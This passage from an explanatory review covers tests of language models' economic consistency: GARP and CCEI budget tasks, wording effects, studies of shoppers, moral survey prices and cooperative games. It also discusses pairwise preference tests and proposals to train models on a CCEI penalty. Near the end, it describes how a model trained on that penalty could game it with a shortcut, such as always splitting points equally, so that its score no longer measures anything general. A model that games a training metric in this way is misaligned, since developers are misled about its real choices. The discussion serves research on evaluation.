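In the first row, the median score for a single run is 0.86, so pooling lowers the score by 0.10 even though the wording has no effect. In the second row, wording B leads to more errors in the model's choices without changing its preference, and the mixed score falls between the two controls. Only the third row has a mixed score below both controls, which is the sign that the wordings conflict.

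One run of each wording is too few to tell a real gap from chance. Ten runs of each give 100 mixed pairs of runs and 45 control pairs within each wording. These pairs share runs, so they aren't independent, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence for a gap. The experimenter can instead use a permutation test, which shuffles the labels A and B among the 20 runs thousands of times and counts how often the mixed pairs score at least as far below the controls as they did with the real labels. A difference in carelessness between the wordings can also produce a significant result, so the mixed average should still be lower than both control averages.

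Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of control for gain-loss wording, repeating identical prompts to measure ordinary variation. Answers to the repeated prompts disagreed in 7.1 percent of comparisons, while answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed in 34.3 percent.

The pooled test misses changes in taste that don't create a contradiction. If the model spends 50 points on meat in one wording and 60 in the other, it never spends more than two thirds of its points on the more expensive food, so the pooled answers on this battery satisfy GARP even though the wording moved 10 points in every task. Comparing the average spending in each task between wordings will catch this.

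### Do violations across wordings count?

If a model passes within each of two wordings but clearly fails when the answers are pooled, Andrews would count that against the model. Andrews recommends writing the formal problem first, generating several descriptions of it, and scoring the answers together, while keeping the role fixed.

The opposing view is that a new description can create a new choice problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that tests of language models treat the prompt's context as the counterpart of a budget. Taken literally, this makes every paraphrase a different budget, so there is no reason to expect the same choice. Economists have also studied people whose choices from a fixed set of options depend on how the options are presented. Buchanan and Foster cite 2008 work by Salant and Rubinstein on this.

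In its strongest form, this view would rule out GARP tests. The prompts in a battery always differ, if only in their prices, and comparing the answers assumes that everything relevant apart from the budget set has stayed the same. Anyone who accepts a GARP score for a single wording has already decided that some differences in the text don't matter, and still has to decide which ones do.

It is reasonable to count a violation across two wordings as incoherence only when the new wording adds no information about the goods, the consequences or the person the model is choosing for. For example, 0.8 kg per point and 1.25 points per kg are the same rate, so a violation across those wordings should count. A violation that appears when tomatoes are listed before meat should count too.

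Giving the model a new role changes whose preferences it should act on. Labeling an allocation as the status quo may or may not give the model a reason to favor it. The label may be arbitrary, or it may suggest that someone chose that allocation for a good reason or that changing it would have drawbacks.

It is also debatable whether gain-loss wording should change a model's choice. The odds are identical, but a person who asks about the chance of failure may be hinting that failure worries them. Zhang and colleagues accept that some variation may be justified when a question leaves out the user's preferences. That justification is weaker in a budget task that states the role, the goods and the payoffs, because the model has less to infer from the wording.

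Counting violations across equivalent wordings also matters in practice, because when a model shops for someone, the seller often writes the description. The model in the third row of the table passes GARP in each wording, yet it would spend 90 of every 100 points on the more expensive food if a seller always listed that food first.

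## Whether a score predicts the model's other choices

People who let a language model shop, invest or negotiate for them will rarely ask it to divide 100 points between two goods, so they care about a budget score mainly as a sign of how the model will choose elsewhere. A model that is consistent in budget tasks might also be consistent in other settings, and the preferences that fit its budget answers might also fit its choices there. Either could be true without the other. For example, a model could keep all the money in one setting and share it equally in another, while being perfectly consistent within each.

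### Consistency in experiments and in shops

The best evidence on whether consistency carries over from one kind of choice to another comes from people. Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how consistently each of 1,055 supermarket customers chose in an experiment with 22 risk tasks and in two years of meat and vegetable purchases. Each risk task listed 11 ways to divide 100 tokens between two accounts. The researchers treated each month of a customer's purchases as one budget task, using the total quantities bought and the average shelf prices.

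The two sets of CCEI scores had a rank correlation of −0.011. A rank correlation is 1 if both scores put the customers in the same order, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. In a sample this large, chance would rarely produce a correlation more than 0.06 from zero, so even a fairly weak link should have been detectable. The other three indices gave correlations between −0.007 and 0.050. Customers who counted as approximate utility maximisers in the experiment were no more likely than the others to count as approximate maximisers in the supermarket (22.5 percent against 23.1 percent).

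A further 302 customers did three kinds of budget task in an experiment, and Chen and colleagues also compared different parts of the supermarket data with each other:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Risk tasks and supermarket purchases | −0.011 |
| Risk tasks and social tasks | 0.412 |
| Risk tasks and food tasks | 0.305 |
| Social tasks and food tasks | 0.254 |
| Supermarket purchases in different food categories | −0.046 to 0.173 |
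| Supermarket purchases in different years | 0.112 to 0.186 |

The food tasks used ham and tomatoes, which the customers could also have bought in the shop. Scores on these tasks were related to scores on gambles, but gamble scores were unrelated to actual food shopping. This suggests that the setting matters more than the goods. The evidence isn't conclusive, because few of the 302 customers shopped often enough for their food-task scores to be compared with their purchases. Even at the highest correlation, 0.412, ranks in one task account for only about 17 percent of the variation in ranks in the other.

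Chen and colleagues offer several explanations. The experiment stated each budget, but the researchers had to construct the supermarket budgets from purchases, and customers may not have noticed the prices. Customers' tastes also shifted. Pooling a customer's spring and autumn purchases lowered the CCEI by 0.012, compared with 0.009 for random splits of the same purchases. Comparisons of mealtimes with other hours, and of discounted with full-price goods, showed similarly small gaps. Noise in the scores also limits how strongly they can correlate with anything.

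The two settings may also require different skills. Shopping is routine, while the experiment poses an unfamiliar problem that people get better at. Participants' average CCEI rose from 0.967 in the first half of the risk tasks to 0.981 in the second. People who shopped on ten more days a month scored about 0.024 higher on their supermarket purchases, but shopping frequency did not significantly predict their score in the experiment. The researchers conclude that consistency may be a set of separate skills. They suspect that scores on the experimental tasks correlate partly because people apply the same rules of thumb to similar screens.

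That last explanation seems the most relevant to language models. If a model passes because it applies a numerical rule to a familiar prompt, its score should predict little beyond how it does on other prompts with the same layout.

The published budget scores cover too few models to show whether a score predicts a model's other choices. Across GPT-3.5 Turbo and the four newer models that Wang, Yao and colleagues tested, average scores on the risk and social tasks correlate at 0.93. But much of that correlation comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored lowest on both. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.53, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with only four models.

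### Putting prices on moral opinions

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, took GARP to a very different kind of choice. The survey asked 39 models how far they agreed with five statements, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements said that it is morally acceptable to:

- withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm
- let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient
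- use personal data without consent for the good of society
- accept some risk to a few people in order to save many
- restrict individual autonomy for the general welfare

Agreeing with a statement doesn't use anything up, so Seror created prices by limiting the answers on offer. If a₁ to a₅ are the five levels of agreement, every option in one round satisfied

2a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅ = 12.

One option might be 3, 2, 1, 2, 1. Agreeing one point more with the first statement would then require agreeing two points less with the others.

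More food is assumed to be better, but more agreement with a statement is not always better, so the rounds started from different corners of the scale. In some, the model had to trade disagreement with one statement against disagreement with another. Before these rounds, each model answered the survey freely. If that answer fell within a round's budget, Seror switched the round to the opposite corner. This kept the model's preferred answer out of reach in every round, so getting closer to it on one statement meant ending up further from it on another. With 32 corners and five price lists, there were 160 priced rounds.

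Each round listed 100 options, drawn at random from the 521 that fit the equation. A model's favourite answer was therefore missing about four times in five, which could force even a consistent model to violate GARP. Seror compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists, rather than requiring a perfect score. A model passed at the 5 percent level if no more than 5 percent of the random choosers scored at least as high.

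| Level of the test | Models that passed, out of 39 | Expected passes if every model chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 (5%) | 0.4 |
| 5% | 7 (18%) | 2 |
| 10% | 9 (23%) | 4 |

Seven of the 39 models passed, which is more than luck would usually produce, so some of them probably followed a consistent pattern. But one or two may have passed by luck. The seven include Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model.

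These results are much worse than the near-perfect scores in two-good budget tasks, although none of the seven models that passed has published budget scores. The difference could come from the format. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores fell when it chose from a list of even 11 bundles, and the lists here had 100 entries of five numbers each. Several models chose "Option 1" every time.

The models may also have had no strong opinions. For the seven that passed, Seror estimated preferred answers between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the neutral 2.5. A model nearly indifferent between the options will look much like a random chooser.

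When asked directly, models tended to agree less with using personal data, restricting autonomy and delegating moral decisions than their budget-set choices implied. Seror treats the estimates from those choices with caution because the models' answers violated GARP, so no single utility function fits them exactly. The models date from October 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them. The study also leaves open whether a model's survey answers predict its advice or actions.

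### From choice tasks to games

A model's preferences can also fail to carry over from one set of choices to another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated preferences from one set of choices and tested them on another. They used three open-weight models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

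Each model did 15 choice tests, of which ten were established tests from economics and psychology and five were the researchers' own designs. Together these had 220 menus, of which 63 were budget lines. Each model also played three games with a scripted partner, whose strategy the prompt disclosed. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and in every round both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10:

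- In the *public goods game*, a contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but also pays the partner, and the two payments add up to more than one token.
- In the *collective-risk dilemma*, players may lose some of the tokens they keep unless their joint contribution reaches a threshold.
- In the *common-pool resource dilemma*, both players draw on a shared stock, which pays less when they both take a lot and can collapse.

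Choices in all three games could also affect an environmental outcome that never entered either player's earnings.

The researchers call their method the Preference-Behavior Model. Its preference part is a utility function that, apart from a constant scale, is

m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × payoff gap + v × environmental outcome.

Here m, q and v are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. The absolute values of m, q and v add up to 1, and q is negative for a player who likes inequality.

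The behavioural part allows for imperfect play. It assumes that a player usually favours actions with higher utility but sometimes looks only one round ahead and sometimes picks at random:

P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full + ω × P_one] + ε/11.

P_full is the probability of the action when the player considers all the remaining rounds, and P_one is the probability when it considers only the current round. ω is how often the player considers only the current round, and ε is how often it picks one of the 11 actions at random. Three more parameters measure how closely choices follow utility, how much later rounds count, and how strongly the player tends to repeat its last action. Without this part, poor planning could look like selfishness.

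With no instructions about what to value, all three models seemed much more generous in the choice tests than in the games. In the tests, a was about 0.5, so they valued the partner's tokens as much as their own. In every game it was close to zero. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner. If only money matters, contributing changes utility by

(1 − a) × (−0.4) + a × 0.8 = 1.2a − 0.4,

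which is positive if a is above one third. A player with the test value of 0.5 should contribute everything, and a player with the game value of 0 should contribute nothing.

Planning errors alone can't explain the difference. In the final round there is nothing left to plan for, but every model in every game still earned more for itself than its test answers predicted. The models also gave the environment less weight in the games than in the tests.

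Abels and colleagues then gave the models 24 persona profiles that described in words how much to care about money, other people, equality and the environment. The estimated preferences broadly followed the instructions, with correlations with the intended values ranging from 0.83 in the choice tests to 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma. But models given the same persona could behave quite differently in different settings. For one persona told to care only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.945 in the choice tests and 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma, but only 0.423 in the common-pool dilemma.

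Preferences estimated in one game were usually a better guide to another game than the choice tests were, especially for the weights on money and the environment. To test prediction directly, the researchers took all the parameters fitted in one game and used them, unchanged, to predict choices in another. The comparison was a hypothetical player who knows the persona's instructions and follows them perfectly:

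| Measure | Parameters from another game, compared with perfect play |
|---|---|
| Share of choices predicted correctly | As good or better in most transfers, with small drops for Qwen in the common-pool dilemma and for Muse from that game to public goods |
| Probability given to the actual choices | Better in every transfer |
| Accuracy across the whole range of 0 to 10 | Better in every transfer |
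| Match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies | Better except from the common-pool dilemma to public goods |
| Match with the resulting payoffs and environmental outcomes | Mixed |

The paper plots the scores behind these comparisons without printing their values, so the size of each advantage is hard to judge. For all three models and on every measure, parameters from the collective-risk dilemma predicted the other two games better than the alternative source did.

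The second measure overstates the advantage over the hypothetical player, which puts nearly all its probability on one action and so does very badly whenever the model chooses anything else. The share of correct predictions is a fairer test, and the advantage is less consistent on it. The games also have a lot in common, including the tokens, the scale from 0 to 10 and the description of the partner. So, as with the shoppers, it is unclear how much of what carries over is a lasting preference and how much is a response to a familiar format.

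The models could still have been coherent in the choice tests. The choices in each test could fit one utility function and the choices in each game another. A high CCEI would then be accurate for the budget tasks but misleading about how generous the model will be in a negotiation. Observing the model in a similar negotiation would be a better way to predict that.

### Why pairwise tests can give a different answer

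In many other studies, researchers ask models which of two outcomes they prefer, without any prices. Mazeika and colleagues, whom Andrews cites, found that larger models were mostly coherent, but later stress tests showed substantial inconsistency.

These findings are compatible because a low error rate can still produce many contradictions. Twenty outcomes form 1,140 possible groups of three. If 1 percent of these groups contain a cycle, the model is consistent in the other 99 percent, but a search of every group will find about 11 cycles. A test that concentrates on difficult comparisons will find cycles in a larger share of the groups it checks.

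Pairwise and budget tests can also give conflicting results for the same model because near-indifference affects them differently. Suppose a model has no preference among three charities and picks at random between each pair. Two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles, so the model will seem intransitive a quarter of the time. Indifference affects budget results much less. A model that picks at random between spending 45 and 55 points on meat never violates GARP on the battery that swaps prices of 1 and 2. Even when small errors do cause a violation, the CCEI stays close to 1, whereas a count of cycles gives trivial and serious cycles the same weight.

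For now, a model's result on a budget battery is only weak evidence about how it will do on pairwise questions, and vice versa. A model with a stable ranking of outcomes may do well on pairwise questions but fail the battery because it misreads the prices. Another model may pass the battery by following a numerical rule that is useless for choosing between two outcomes described in words. Giving both kinds of test to the same models would show how often each happens.

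### Training a model to be coherent

Andrews proposes using the CCEI to train models as well as to test them. During training, a developer would give the model batches of invented budget tasks, score each batch, and apply a penalty of

1 − CCEI.

A batch that scores 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.2, and a batch that satisfies GARP gets none. Nobody has to decide which answers are correct, so a developer could generate as many tasks as needed. Andrews suggests varying the context between batches, for example from groceries to a retirement portfolio to the use of time.

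Andrews describes a related experiment in which Aguiar and Kashaev fine-tuned a time-series model, an AI system that forecasts sequences of numbers, on artificial data that satisfied GARP. (Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new data.) The model became substantially better at predicting what consumers would choose. This suggests that training on GARP-consistent data helps a model forecast consumers' choices, but it isn't evidence that penalising a language model for GARP violations would improve its own choices.

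Training a model on a score can change what the score measures. In a model that hasn't been trained on it, a high CCEI might reflect something general, such as reading prices carefully or keeping track of what the goods are for, which would also help with other choices. Training rewards anything that raises the score, including shortcuts that help with nothing else.

An obvious shortcut is to spend half the points on each good, which brings the penalty to zero whether the choice involves groceries, pensions or time. A model that learned this rule would recommend the same split between shares and bonds to a 25-year-old and a 64-year-old. Its perfect score wouldn't predict how it answers a moral question or behaves in a negotiation.

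Even if training improved every model in a general way, it would worsen the ceiling problem, because scores that are all close to 1 can't predict differences in the models' other choices.

Research on beliefs gives some reason to hope that a score will predict a model's other choices. Andrews cites three studies. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate a system that updates its beliefs correctly, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Paleka and colleagues (2025) found that the consistency of a model's forecasts predicted their accuracy. Chandak and colleagues (2025) found that training on the outcomes of forecasts also made the forecasts more consistent, although the training did not target consistency.

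It is uncertain whether the results for beliefs would extend to a CCEI penalty. The more accurate a set of forecasts is, the less room it has for contradiction, but budget choices have no right answers to guide the training, and many different rules avoid contradictions.

A developer could test this by training a model with the penalty on grocery and investment tasks only, then testing it on increasingly different ones: the same tasks with prices in points per unit, budget tasks with a third good, pairwise choices, and games. A second copy of the model should get the same training without the penalty, because practice alone might improve its scores. If the penalised model does better than the copy only on the original tasks, it has learned a rule for that format. If it also does better on pairwise choices and games, the training has probably made it more consistent in general.

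The developer should also compare how the model divides its points before and after training, since the penalty doesn't depend on what the model preferred at the start. A model that used to give a stranger 30 percent of the money could remove its contradictions by always giving 30 percent, or by never giving anything.
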